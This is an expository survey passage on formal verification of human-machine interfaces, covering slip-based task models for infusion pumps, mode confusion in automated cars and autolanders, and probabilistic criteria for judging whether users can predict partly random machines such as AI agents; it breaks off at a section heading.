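A person can know exactly how a machine works and still press the wrong button. Rushby's model of a forgetful pilot allowed for one kind of lapse. In *Generating Erroneous Human Behavior from Strategic Knowledge in Task Models*, Bolton and Bass allow for many more by modelling what the user does instead of what the user believes. Their task model breaks a goal into activities and single actions, with conditions for when each activity should start, repeat and finish. A program then adds slips, in which the user fails to pay attention to one of these conditions and may skip an activity, repeat it, or start it at the wrong time.

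Bolton and Bass tried this on a pump that lets hospital patients give themselves pain medication. A practitioner sets the dose, the minimum delay between doses and the maximum amount per hour, then starts the treatment. To keep the model small, they recorded each setting only as correct or incorrect. They wanted to verify that the pump never delivers medication with an incorrect setting.

| Design and procedure | Slips allowed | Result |
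|---|---|---|
| Original pump and procedure | 0 | Passes |
| Original pump and procedure | 1 | Fails: the practitioner skips changing the delay and accepts the wrong value |
| Pump refuses to start until the practitioner has reviewed the settings | 1 | Passes |
| Original pump, with training to review the settings before starting | 1 | Passes |
| Either repair | 2 | Fails |

The first failures found with two slips were rather unrealistic, because the practitioner had to mistake the delay-setting screen for the one that starts the treatment. Bolton and Bass removed that slip and searched again. In the new failure with the modified pump, the practitioner skipped the delay both when entering the settings and when reviewing them. With the modified training, the practitioner skipped the delay and then started the treatment without the review. Both failures are plausible, and Bolton and Bass saw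 no obvious way to prevent them by changing the pump or the training.

The two-model check would not flag the skipped delay, because the practitioner knows the correct procedure and the display shows which setting is on the screen and its value. Bolton and Bass's method, on the other hand, does not generate errors that come from wrong knowledge, such as Lankenau's belief about the wheels. The table adds examples to their comparison of the available methods.

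| What the analyst models besides the machine | A problem this can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | A pump display that hides the fact that medicine is flowing | Whether this would mislead anyone, and why |
| What the user believes | An autopilot that cancels a capture the pilot still expects | A skipped step in a procedure the user knows |
| What the user does, including slips | A treatment started with the wrong delay | A false belief about how the machine works |
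| The mental processes behind the user's actions | Errors that follow from those processes | Errors whose causes the analyst has not included |

The choice of slips matters as much as the choice of user model. Some programs generate errors by altering single actions, such as by repeating or delaying them. Others, including Bolton and Bass's, start from failures of attention. Bolton, Molinaro and Houser report in *A Formal Method for Assessing the Impact of Task-based Erroneous Human Behavior* that, on a pain pump and a radiation therapy machine, neither kind could reproduce the failures the other had found. Their combined method accounts for both. They also applied it to the firing procedures of an Apache helicopter and found both known and new problems.

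This kind of search treats every permitted slip alike, however rare. Bolton and Bass had to decide for themselves that mistaking one screen for another was too unlikely to matter. *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior*, by Bolton, Zheng and Kang, adds probabilities to the analysis. This could make such decisions less arbitrary if analysts have good estimates of how often people make each error.

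### Drivers in cars with several levels of automation

Analysts can see which errors people make by observing them, without first guessing what they believe. Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, had 16 people drive a modified Volvo XC90 on a public highway in Gothenburg in September 2022. The car offered manual driving and two levels of automation. At Level 2, it steered and controlled its speed, but the driver had to supervise it and remained responsible. At Level 3, the driver could do something else until the car asked them to take over.

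The researchers simulated Level 3 by having one person, hidden in the back seat, drive the car while another controlled the driver's display. All the participants regularly used adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. They received an introduction like the one a buyer might get at a dealership, then drove for about 45 minutes, with Level 3 available for about eight of those minutes. The researchers filmed them describing their thoughts aloud as they drove, then interviewed them.

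Kim and colleagues observed drivers accidentally switching off Level 2, getting confused about the mode after leaving Level 3, and misidentifying the active mode. The researchers blame car designs that require people to operate several modes that are hard to tell apart. They cite an earlier experiment by Feldhütter and colleagues, in which drivers who alternated between two levels of automation made more mode errors than those who had only one.

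These findings show that drivers make such errors on real roads, even when a display indicates the mode. They are much weaker evidence of how often owners make the same errors after months of practice, because there were only 16 participants and all were new to the car. Kim and colleagues also cite several studies in which trained drivers made fewer mode errors than untrained ones, so some of the confusion may well fade with experience.

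These errors would need different formal methods. Drivers could switch off Level 2 with a button, the brake or a long press on the accelerator. Doing so by accident may be a slip, which calls for a task model. The two-model check would suit confusion after leaving Level 3, because it tests whether the driver has enough information to know which mode comes next. The same check could also be applied to Level 2, which stopped steering when it could not detect the lane markings but continued to control the speed, so one level covered two patterns of behaviour.

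Kim and colleagues also include a problem that neither method would ordinarily find. A driver may know that the car is at Level 2 but not realise that this requires constant supervision. Because this mistake is about the driver's job rather than the machine, an analyst could catch it only by including the driver's duties in the model.

The study was exploratory and did not test predictions from a formal model. Such a test would compute the error states of a car like this one, then compare how often drivers make mistakes in those states and in others. Rushby's work on the MD-88 and Combéfis's on the Therac-25 started from known failures, so neither shows how many of the states flagged by the check would ever confuse anyone.

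A test would also need a reliable way to tell when drivers are confused. In *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs*, van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues (2025) reviewed the options for the Dutch research organisation TNO. The Dutch government is considering whether to include interaction with the driver in its approval of new vehicles, and TNO examined whether SOTIF, an existing safety standard covering dangers that arise when a system is working as designed, could help. TNO chose mode confusion as its test case and ran pilot tests.

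The TNO report attributes mode confusion to users misperceiving what the system is doing, misunderstanding how it works, and misinterpreting what this means for safety. In one example, a car slows on an incline and the driver thinks that adaptive cruise control has reacted to traffic ahead. The driver feels the same deceleration in both cases, so the two causes are masked, in Heymann and Degani's terms. The driver may then rely on the system to handle traffic it has not detected.

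None of the measures that van der Ploeg and colleagues describe is sufficient alone. Questionnaires depend on how drivers understand the questions and rate themselves. Drivers may be slow to take over because they are tired or inattentive. Heart rate and eye movements indicate stress or mental effort, but the instruments can interfere with normal driving. In 2020, Kurpiers and colleagues proposed combining a questionnaire about the driver's mental model with data on where the driver looks and how they drive. This is slower and harder to do on a large scale, but it could distinguish drivers who have learned the wrong rule from those who know the right one but don't act on it.

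## What if the outcome also depends on speed, time and traffic?

A driver can know which mode a car is in and still be unable to predict the result of a command. For example, if a traffic light turns yellow as the car approaches, whether the car can brake in time depends on its speed and its distance from the intersection. A diagram with modes such as "braking" and "accelerating" includes neither.

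Rushby's model of the MD-88 autopilot has the same gap. It includes an event for getting close to the selected altitude, but the event can happen at any moment because the model doesn't represent altitude. An analyst can use the model to find possible surprises, but not to work out whether the pilot would have time to recover from one. That requires a hybrid model, which keeps the modes and gives each one equations for how quantities such as speed and position change while the machine is in that mode. The mode can then change when a quantity crosses a threshold, as well as when the user gives a command.

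Oishi, Mitchell and colleagues (2008), in *Invariance-Preserving Abstractions of Hybrid Systems*, work through the yellow light example. Their car can brake at 4 m/s², accelerate at 2 m/s² and travel at up to 24 m/s (86 km/h). The light stays yellow for 4 seconds, the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, and the intersection is 10 metres long. The car must not be in the intersection when the light is red.

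At 24 m/s, the car travels 36 metres before the driver reacts and another 72 while braking, so it can stop only if it was at least 108 metres away. In 4 seconds it covers 96 metres, so it can get through only if it was at most 86 metres away. Between 86 and 108 metres, the driver will break the rule whatever they do. At 12 m/s, the driver can always obey the rule, and between about 36 and 44 metres they can either stop or get through.

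Oishi and colleagues turn each region of speed and distance into one state of an ordinary state machine, and each crossing between regions into an internal event. They then reduce this machine to a dashboard device with five messages: continue driving, slow to stop, accelerate, accelerate or brake, and unsafe. Once the equations have determined which differences in speed and distance matter to the driver, the earlier methods for state machines apply.

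### Four properties of a cruise control

Byrnes and Sturton, in *Evaluating a Specification for its Support of Mode Awareness*, analysed the 2018 edition of ISO 15622, the international standard for adaptive cruise control. They chose the type of system that can bring the car to a complete stop. Their model has seven modes:

- **Off.**
- **Standby.** The system is on but is not controlling the car.
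- **Speed Control.** The car keeps to the speed the driver has set.
- **Following.** The car keeps its distance from the one in front.
- **Hold.** The car has stopped behind a stopped car.
- **Override.** The driver is pressing the accelerator.
- **Error.** The system has a fault.

The system switches by itself between Speed Control and Following, depending on which calls for the lower speed. In Hold, a timer runs. If the car in front moves off soon enough, the system returns to Following. Otherwise, it goes to Standby. The driver in this model can see the car's speed but not the timer. Where the standard's wording allows more than one next mode, the model allows all of them.

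Byrnes and Sturton took four of the six suspicious features on Leveson's list and wrote a property for the absence of each. In the formulas, *m* is the mode, *u* is the driver's input (nil if there is none), *e* is the input from the surroundings, *v* is the value of every variable in the system, and *v̂* is the value of only those the driver can see. A prime marks the next mode. The numbers 1 and 2 mark two copies of the system.

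| Property | Formula | What a violation means |
|---|---|---|
| Direct mode changes only | (u₁ = nil) → (m₁ = m₁′) | The mode can change when the driver does nothing |
| Determinism | (m₁ = m₂) ∧ (u₁ = u₂) ∧ (e₁ = e₂) ∧ (v₁ = v₂) → (m₁′ = m₂′) | Even complete knowledge of the present does not settle the next mode |
| Consistent behaviour | (m₁ = m₂) ∧ (u₁ = u₂) ∧ (e₁ = e₂) ∧ (v̂₁ = v̂₂) → (m₁′ = m₂′) | The next mode can depend on something hidden |
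| Operator authority | (m₁ = m₂) ∧ (u₁ ≠ nil) ∧ (u₂ ≠ nil) ∧ (u₁ = u₂) → (m₁′ = m₂′) | The same command in the same mode can have different results, depending on hidden variables or the surroundings |

A single run is enough to violate "direct mode changes only", because the program can detect that the mode changed without a command. Violating any of the other three takes more than one run. Suppose the driver presses the button to leave Standby and the car enters Following. That run is fine by itself, but the same press could also have led to Speed Control, and finding this out takes a second run that starts the same way and ends differently.

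Byrnes and Sturton therefore run two copies of the model together and search for a step at which the copies diverge. The comparison of two identical gearboxes whose drivers hear the same chimes worked the same way. Computer scientists use the term "hyperproperty" for a property that compares runs, and "self-composition" for the use of two copies.

The three formulas differ in how much the copies must share. For determinism, they must share everything. For consistent behaviour, hidden variables such as the Hold timer may differ, and for operator authority the traffic may differ too. Byrnes and Sturton conclude that a system with operator authority must also have consistent behaviour, and that one with consistent behaviour must also be deterministic. However, the operator authority formula as written ignores moments when the driver does nothing, so operator authority implies consistent behaviour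 only for the driver's commands.

They listed every violation by having a model checker called UCLID find one, add it to the property as an exception and search again until none remained. Joshi and colleagues had used exceptions similarly to find every route into an autopilot's Roll mode, but part of their work needed an analyst to guide the proofs.

### From confusion to collision

The first phase of the study lists cases in which the driver may believe the car is in one mode when it is in another. Many of these may be harmless, so the next two phases estimate which could cause a crash.

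In the second phase, Byrnes and Sturton wrote a table of what a driver would do for each mode they might believe the car is in. The action also depends on whether the driver wants to go straight or change lanes, and on whether the car in front is speeding up or slowing down. For example, if the car in front slows while the driver is going straight, a driver who believes their own car is in Following does nothing, but one who believes it is in Speed Control brakes.

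The third phase models this driver on a road with one car in front and one behind. The driver has two possible goals and each of the other cars has two possible actions, which makes eight scenarios. The cars start 4.5 metres apart, at speeds of up to 40 m/s. A confused driver first does what would suit the wrong mode, then realises the mistake and corrects it 1.5 seconds later. A program called dReach uses the equations of motion to search for starting conditions that lead to a collision.

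Some starting conditions lead to a crash no matter how well the driver understands the car. Byrnes and Sturton therefore compare the set of safe starting conditions for a confused driver with the set for a driver who knows the mode. If confusion makes the safe set smaller, they count the case as dangerous.

| Property violated | Violations | Potentially dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Determinism | 46 | 24 |
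| Consistent behaviour | 38 | 12 |
| Operator authority | 8 | 8 |
| Direct mode changes only | 24 | 18 |
| Total | 116 | 62 |

Each violation counts only once, even if it breaks more than one property. Believing that the car is in Following when it is in Speed Control, Standby, Off or Error is dangerous in all four scenarios where the driver goes straight, because the driver expects the system to brake for the car ahead and it will not. Believing that the car is in Speed Control when it is in Following is dangerous in all four lane-change scenarios.

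Byrnes and Sturton traced the 116 violations to seven ambiguities, and some violations have more than one cause. Two of the ambiguities account for most of the dangerous violations. The standard allows automatic exits from Hold without giving the conditions for them, which contributes to 25 dangerous violations. It also does not specify which of two simultaneous events takes priority. If the driver presses cancel just as the car in front slows down, the system could go to Standby or to Following. The paper's table attributes 25 dangerous violations to this second ambiguity, although its text gives 32.

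Clearer wording could resolve four of the seven. Byrnes and Sturton propose, for instance, that system errors should take priority over the driver's commands, and the driver's commands over changes in traffic. They leave the other three to the interface, which would have to indicate when the Hold timer runs out, when the system enters Error, and when it switches between Following and Speed Control.

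### Judging a standard before there is a car

The main advantage of checking a standard is that rewording a paragraph costs much less than changing a car. The analyst also doesn't need a display, a manual or a guess about what drivers believe.

The standard lets manufacturers choose whether the system enters Speed Control or Following after Standby. A manufacturer that picks one and explains it has removed the ambiguity for its own customers. Byrnes and Sturton write that if a system violates determinism, probably no interface could make it usable. That may be true of a car whose next mode is random, but a violation in a standard means only that two compliant cars may differ, which could still confuse someone who drives both.

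The violations of "direct mode changes only" also need to be interpreted carefully. Adaptive cruise control is meant to switch to Following without a command, so every useful version will violate the property. Because the driver in the model sees only the speed, some of the inconsistent behaviour would disappear in a car whose display showed more. The 116 cases are best read as places where a manufacturer has to make a decision or add a signal.

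The danger ratings depend heavily on the driver in the model, who may have the mode wrong but otherwise follows the table perfectly and always recovers after 1.5 seconds. Real drivers are sometimes much slower to notice a mode error, as the road studies suggest, which would make confusion more dangerous than the model implies. But they also watch the road, and many would brake for a slowing car whatever mode they thought they were in, which would reduce the danger. The starting gap matters too, since a car at 30 m/s covers 4.5 metres in 0.15 seconds. It is hard to say how the total of 62 would change if the cars started at a more normal distance.

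### Landing or going around

In a go-around, a pilot abandons a landing and climbs away, for instance because there is debris on the runway. In 1994, seven people died near Toulouse when an Airbus A330 stalled during a test of a go-around with a simulated engine failure. Oishi and colleagues attribute the stall to an unexpected combination of the aircraft's dynamics, its automatic protections and confusing indications in the cockpit.

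Oishi, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Hybrid Verification of an Interface for an Automatic Landing*, a 2002 study whose authors include Claire Tomlin and Asaf Degani, asked whether a cockpit display gives the pilot enough information to land or go around safely. During an automatic landing, the autopilot controls the thrust *T* and the angle *α* at which the wing meets the air. These determine how the aircraft's speed *V*, flight path angle *γ* and altitude *z* change:

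*dV/dt* = (*T* cos *α* − *D* − *mg* sin *γ*) / *m*

*dγ/dt* = (*T* sin *α* + *L* − *mg* cos *γ*) / (*mV*)

*dz/dt* = *V* sin *γ*

Here *L* is lift, *D* is drag, *m* is the aircraft's mass and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The pilot sets the landing gear and the flaps, which extend from the wing and provide extra lift at low speed. Each setting changes the lift or drag, so each combination of settings has its own version of the equations.

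The model allows speeds from about 56 to 87 m/s just before touchdown, when the flaps are fully extended. For a go-around, the pilot must partly retract the flaps, which raises the minimum speed to about 64 m/s. An aircraft at 60 m/s is therefore fast enough to land but too slow for the go-around flap setting.

The aircraft must be able to stay within its limits as well as be within them now. In *Aircraft Autolander Safety Analysis Through Optimal Control-Based Reach Set Computation*, Bayen, Mitchell and colleagues give the example of an aircraft just above its stalling speed and already descending steeply, which may be bound to stall or descend too fast whatever anyone does. The program works backwards from the limits to find every combination of speed, angle and altitude from which some choice of thrust and wing angle keeps the aircraft safe. Oishi and colleagues computed this safe region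 for landing and for going around. The pilot can safely do either only where the two regions overlap.

They then turned the regions into states, as with the yellow light, and used Degani and Heymann's method to compare the result with a state machine for the display. If the display shows the same thing inside and outside the overlap, starting a go-around has two possible outcomes, and the pilot cannot tell in advance which will occur, as with the gearbox lever.

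The 2002 model assumed that the pilot follows the standard procedure and moves the flaps at the same moment as starting the go-around. In 2008, Oishi and colleagues let the pilot start the go-around and move the flaps at different times. The region from which a go-around is safe became considerably larger, because the aircraft can gain speed before the flaps retract. In the model, a pilot who follows the standard procedure exactly will therefore sometimes leave the safe region when waiting a little before moving the flaps would have kept the aircraft inside it. From some other states, the aircraft can land safely but cannot safely go around at all.

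The 2008 analysis produced a state machine with 111 states. Oishi and colleagues reduced it to a proposed display that recommends actions to the pilot and crosses out any that would make the aircraft unsafe. They also report, very briefly, that the method correctly predicted problems in tests on a commercial flight simulator.

The computed regions are the largest possible. They assume that the autopilot makes the best available correction whenever the aircraft reaches the edge of a region, which a real autopilot may not do. The model also omits gusts and assumes, like the other formal checks, that the pilot takes in everything on the display. A designer would want a margin inside the computed boundary before telling a pilot that a go-around is safe.

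### A descent that turns into a climb

On 24 September 1994, Tarom Flight 381, an Airbus A310 flying from Bucharest to Paris, was descending to land when it suddenly began to climb steeply. *Formal Modeling and Analysis for Interactive Hybrid Systems* (Bass, Feigh and colleagues, 2011) explains the feature responsible, using the similar version on the Airbus A320.

The pilot can tell the autopilot to descend at a fixed angle. If the descent is steep, the aircraft may exceed its maximum safe speed even with the engines at idle. The autopilot then protects the aircraft by switching to a mode that gives priority to speed. This is a descent mode if the altitude selected on the control panel is below the aircraft, and a climb mode with maximum thrust if it is above. Crews preparing to land usually select the altitude they would need for a go-around, which is above them by the end of the descent.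 On Flight 381, the pilots disconnected the autopilot but left the automatic throttle on. The aircraft pitched up violently and stalled. Airbus later changed the protection so that it adjusts the angle of descent without changing the mode.

Rushby and others had already studied this surprise using a model of the autopilot and a model of the pilot. Bass and colleagues, who include Rushby, accept the objection that this earlier work did not model the aircraft. Pilots are surprised by what the aircraft does, and they may not know what state the autopilot is in.

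They added the aircraft without differential equations. They argue that people can simulate flight only roughly in their heads, so a rough model should be enough to find most surprises. Their model uses simple rules, for example that altitude increases if the nose is pointing up. From one step to the next, altitude and speed may change in any way the rules permit. As with Rushby's simplified models, the search may raise false alarms but should not miss a surprise within its range, because the rules are meant to allow everything a real aircraft could do. The user model, which they call a mental model, records only whether the pilots expect to climb, descend or fly level. The search raises an alarm if the pilots expect to descend and the aircraft climbs strongly.

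The model checker found a counterexample in a fraction of a second, but it was absurd. The airspeed jumped from 200 to 401 in one step, which triggered the protection, and later fell to zero. Bass and colleagues added a rule that the airspeed could change by no more than 10 in each step, tied changes in altitude more closely to the angle of the nose, and ran the search again. The new counterexample was much more like a real flight:

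1. The aircraft is at 3,000 feet, with a selected altitude of 3,291.
2. The pilots begin a descent at a speed of about 200.
3. They extend the flaps, which lowers the maximum speed from 400 to 180.
4. The autopilot changes to the climbing mode, and the aircraft climbs to 3,291 feet.

The scenario is still partly unrealistic. The aircraft makes almost the whole climb in a single step, with its nose barely raised, and Bass and colleagues chose the speed limits somewhat arbitrarily because they did not know the true ones. They also knew which surprise they were looking for. But the exercise does show that an analyst can, with little effort, start with a very crude model of the aircraft and add only as much physics as the counterexamples require.

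The next step is to run the counterexample in an accurate simulator to check whether that combination of events is physically possible. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby combined the two methods on the Tarom incident in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (2013), and found that model checking alone had difficulty with a system of this kind. Their second paper, *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Human Performance Simulation* (2014), reports that both methods identified the surprise on Flight 381 and that the simulation identified others caused by the same protection.

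Simulation found surprises that an exhaustive search had not found, because a search is exhaustive only for the model and the question the analyst gives it. The 2011 alarm, for example, responds only to a strong climb during an expected descent, and Bass and colleagues limited that search to sequences of at most 20 steps.

### What a complete search costs

A model checker can in principle visit every state of a finite machine, but a hybrid model has infinitely many states, because speed alone can take any value within a range. No program can decide, for every hybrid model, whether it will ever reach a given bad state. The digits of a continuous quantity can store as much information as a computer's memory, so such a program could also decide whether any given computer program ever stops, which is impossible.

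Researchers get around this by giving up some accuracy or speed. Bass and colleagues gave up modelling motion accurately. Byrnes and Sturton's program allows a small numerical error, so a collision it reports may be a near miss. Oishi and colleagues kept realistic equations, but their finer calculations took up to a day for three continuous quantities. Each further quantity multiplies the work, much as extra variables do in a finite machine. According to Bayen and colleagues, such calculations could handle two quantities in the late 1990s and four or five by 2007. Bolton and colleagues put the limit for hybrid methods at about half a dozen in 2013. Approximate methods have since handled hundreds, but only for systems with much simpler equations than those of a landing aircraft.

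The extra effort helps designers decide which surprises to deal with first. Heymann and Degani's check rejects a design for a single error state, whether the result would be a wrong label or a crash. Byrnes and Sturton's ranking lets a committee with limited time begin with the 62 violations that could cause a collision. This ranking also differs from the order their properties suggest. They regard a lack of determinism as the most confusing flaw, but only about half of the determinism violations were dangerous, compared with three-quarters of the indirect mode changes and all eight violations of operator authority.

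A ranking like this measures whether a surprise can do harm, not how likely it is. The other 54 violations are only probably harmless, since a curve, a pedestrian or a third car might make some of them dangerous. The ranking also treats every collision alike. In *Reachability analysis for continuous systems under shared control*, Matni and Oishi offer a finer scale for cases where a person and an automatic system steer at the same time. They sort situations into safe, marginally safe and recoverably safe, based on whether human input helps the automation, has no effect on it or works against it. A display based on that scale could warn pilots while they still have time to correct the problem.

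## What would adequacy mean for a machine that is partly random?

The original check determines whether a surprise is possible, but not how likely it is. This suits a gearbox or an autopilot, because designers can usually remove a surprise once they know about it. It is much less suitable for a language model or a car whose braking relies partly on a trained neural network. Such a system may work nearly all the time and still fail occasionally for reasons no one could have foreseen.

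### Assumptions that a trained system breaks

The original check assumes that the machine is deterministic. A language model draws each word, or piece of a word, from a list of candidates with a probability for each, so the same request can produce different answers. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect on AI agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks such as changing code or managing a database, by running each task several times. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of the runs, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64. One that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds. This is in the spirit of the original check, since users can plan around a machine that never works. The paper reports that across 15 models released over 24 months, large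 gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability.

A company can switch off the random draw and always take the most probable word, but rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic can still change the output, and so can rewording the request. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan". The user thinks of these as one command, so even a fully deterministic machine can look random if it responds to them differently.

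The original check also needs a finite machine model that the analyst can search. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces can receive 10¹⁰⁰ different requests of only 20 pieces, and no designer wrote down rules for answering them. Getting a small model of such a system, with believable probabilities, is a separate problem.

Even if a user's model of a machine is good, it may not stay good for long. When a manufacturer changes an autopilot, it can issue a new manual. A company that runs a language model on its own computers can replace it overnight without changing the interface, and an assistant that keeps notes on earlier conversations changes its behaviour without any update.

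Specification classes are often blurred too. Whether a gearbox is in Low is clear, but people may disagree about whether an answer is helpful. Rabanser and colleagues use a second language model to judge whether an agent has broken a rule, and weight each violation at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for its severity. The boundary between the classes then depends on another machine that is partly random. The examples below use tasks that still have sharp classes, such as whether an agent has deleted a file or whether a car has braked.

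### Why the old tests reject or accept almost everything

Suppose a driving aid is meant to brake when the car ahead brakes hard, and does so 99.9% of the time. A nondeterministic state machine without probabilities represents only that the aid may or may not brake. Whichever result the manual lists, the composite model can reach an error state, so the design fails the check. An aid that worked half the time would fail in the same way. The problem is worse for language models, because nearly every word has some chance of coming next. Almost any output can follow any request, so the check rejects every user model that has to distinguish two kinds of output.

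Full control, by contrast, is too lenient, because it lets the user model include observations that never happen. Combéfis and Pecheur suggest treating these as observations delayed indefinitely. If braking is an observation, an aid that fails to brake therefore passes, because its braking counts as delayed. The aid also passes the refinement test that Bredereke and Lankenau used on the wheelchair, as long as the manual includes a warning that it might not brake.

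### What a display could show in time

Some of a user's uncertainty is about things already settled inside the machine when the user has to act, and a display could show these. The rest is about things settled only afterwards, which no display can show in time.

Take an invented driving aid that is degraded 5% of the time, say because its camera is dirty. When degraded, it fails to brake on 10% of the occasions when it should. Otherwise it fails on 0.1% of them. Its overall failure rate is

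0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.00595, or about 0.6%.

The dirt on the camera is hidden state that exists before the car ahead brakes, so a warning light could reveal it. A dirty camera misses one braking in ten, but whether it misses this one may depend on a flash of glare half a second later.

We can now add an imperfect light that comes on in 90% of the cases where the aid is degraded and in 5% of the cases where nothing is wrong.

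| What the driver sees | Share of the time | Chance that the aid is degraded | Chance that it fails to brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No light fitted | 100% | 5% | 0.6% |
| Imperfect light, on | 9.25% | 49% | 4.9% |
| Imperfect light, off | 90.75% | 0.6% | 0.15% |
| Perfect light, on | 5% | 100% | 10% |
| Perfect light, off | 95% | 0% | 0.1% |

The light separates risky occasions from safe ones without changing the overall failure rate. Even with the imperfect light, failure is about thirty times as likely on the risky occasions as on the safe ones. The last two rows show the limit of what sorting can achieve. To get the failure rate below 10% with a dirty camera, or below 0.1% with a clean one, the designer has to improve the machine.

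This division depends on when the user has to commit. Software usually gets its random numbers from a formula, so the next draw is technically hidden state too. The only practical way to display it is to run the machine first and show the result. For example, an AI agent can draft an email and wait for approval. Another run might have produced a different draft, but the user can read this one before anything irreversible happens.

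### A tolerance for error

A probabilistic version of the two-model check has to allow a small chance of being wrong. The criterion below was devised for this purpose and is not an established standard, although researchers in other fields have studied its components. In human factors, Bolton and colleagues attached probabilities to the operator's errors, whereas this criterion attaches them to the machine's behavior.

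Let *h* be everything the user has perceived so far, including any command just given, and let *c* be the specification class that the user model predicts next. For a tolerance δ, the user model is adequate if

*P*(next state is in *c* | *h*) ≥ 1 − δ

The formula leaves open where it has to hold, and there are at least three plausible answers:

- **On average.** The user's predictions are right often enough over all histories, each weighted by how often it occurs.
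- **After every history.** They are right often enough whatever the user has perceived.
- **In every hidden state.** They are right often enough whatever state the machine is really in.

The demands get stricter down the list. The chance of error after a history is a weighted average over the hidden states consistent with that history, so a design that passes in every hidden state also passes after every history, and therefore on average. If δ is zero and the average gives some weight to every possible history, all three demands are equivalent to the original requirement that no possible prediction is wrong.

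With a tolerance of 1%, the driving aid without a light passes on average, where its chance of failure is 0.6%, but not in the degraded state, where the chance is 10%. Whether it passes after a given history depends on what the driver has noticed. On a first trip, the chance of failure is 0.6%. If the aid has just failed once, there is an 84% chance that it is degraded, and if the camera stays as it is, an 8.4% chance that it fails again next time. This is above the tolerance, so the aid does not pass after every history, and a driver who has seen it fail should no longer trust it.

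A tolerance of 1% is also generous, because a 1% error rate gives a 63% chance of at least one surprise over 100 independent uses. Rabanser and colleagues cite a target in US aviation of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A sensible tolerance depends on how bad the error would be and how often people use the machine, so one device may need several tolerances.

### What the average hides

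Recent work on AI systems mostly defines predictability as an average. The review *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) defines predictability by whether the system is correct when it is confident. This property is called calibration. For example, a calibrated system succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. Rabanser and colleagues also measure calibration. They group tasks by reported confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its success rate.

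Calibration is useful, but it does not make an interface adequate. If the driving aid always displayed "99.4% reliable", it would be almost perfectly calibrated, but the driver would learn nothing from it about the camera. Rabanser and colleagues recognize this and base their overall predictability rating on the Brier score, which also rewards a system for distinguishing likely successes from likely failures. They compute it as 1 minus the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The constant display scores 0.9941. Confidence based on the imperfect light scores 0.9943, and a perfect light would raise the score to 0.9946. For a machine that rarely fails, then, a warning that matters a great deal to the driver barely changes the score. The score is more informative about agents that fail often.

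They also report how well confidence separates successes from failures. This measure would take the light into account, since about three-quarters of the aid's failures happen while the light is on, but they leave it out of their overall rating. They also leave out safety, arguing that an average can hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%. The same argument seems to apply to predictability.

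An average also depends on whom it covers. The driving aid meets the 1% tolerance only if it is degraded less than about 9% of the time. For someone who drives on muddy roads and has a dirty camera 20% of the time, the failure rate is 2.1%. The manufacturer could truthfully report a pass for its customers overall, and this driver could not tell that the result did not apply to them.

### When more information turns a pass into a fail

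Requiring adequacy in every hidden state is too strict for judging a display, because even a perfect light leaves a 10% chance of failure when the camera is dirty. That requirement is better suited to deciding whether the machine is good enough to sell.

The history version is closest to the purpose of the original check, because it depends on what the user is in a position to know. But it needs repair, because adding a useful warning light can make an interface fail. A new driver with no light faces a 0.6% chance of failure, which passes. If the car has the light, the same driver faces a 4.9% chance whenever it is on, which fails. In the original check, extra information can never turn a pass into a fail, because it only shrinks the set of states the machine might be in. With probabilities, it can also raise the chance of the bad states.

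The problem is that the user model still predicts that the aid will brake, whether or not the light is on. A sensible manual would instruct drivers to brake for themselves when it is on. The criterion should therefore apply only after histories in which the user should rely on the machine according to the user model. With this change, a driver who sees no light on the dashboard faces a 0.15% chance of failure. This would satisfy a tolerance of 0.2%, which the aid without a light could not. But the driver has to do without the aid 9.25% of the time, and nothing is wrong with it for slightly more than half of that time.

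The driver's memory matters here, as it did with the gearbox chimes. Suppose the light comes on, then checks the camera again and goes off. If the camera has not changed and the light's errors on the two checks are independent, the chance of failure is now 1.0%, more than six times what it would be if the driver had looked only once and seen no light. A manual based only on the present state of the light would therefore not meet the 0.2% tolerance. The designer could ask drivers to remember that the light had been on, but keeping the light on until someone has cleaned the camera would be better. For the same reason, the manual would have to tell drivers to stop relying on the aid after any failure.

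### What probabilistic model checking can compute

Probabilistic model checking extends the usual search to models whose transitions have probabilities. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces 25 years of growth in its methods and applications. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026), a tutorial, lists eight programs that do this kind of checking. The simplest model these programs handle is a Markov chain, in which the probability of each transition depends only on the present state.

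To find the chance of ever reaching an error state, the program treats the chance from each state as an unknown. It sets this chance to 1 for error states and to 0 for states that can never lead to one. For every other state, it writes an equation setting the chance equal to the average of the successors' chances, weighted by the transition probabilities. Computers can solve very large sets of such equations. *Quantifying Opacity* (2013) uses the same approach to compute how much a random system reveals to an observer on average, and the computation time grows only moderately with the size of the model.

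Checking every hidden state is also easy. The program from the original check already visits every reachable pair of a machine state and a user-model state. At each pair, it now adds up the probabilities of the transitions that lead to a class the user does not expect and compares the total with δ.

Averages are harder to calculate when users give commands, because the result depends on how often they give each one. If these frequencies are unknown, the analyst can use a Markov decision process, a model that treats commands as free choices, and have a program find the worst case over all ways of choosing. The standard calculation assumes an imaginary user who can see the hidden state and pick the worst command for it, so the result is a safe upper limit but may be far too pessimistic. Restricting this user to what the display shows is more realistic, but *Probabilistic Opacity for Markov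 Decision Processes* (2014) shows that several such questions then have no general solution, even for a user with finite memory.

### Searching the histories

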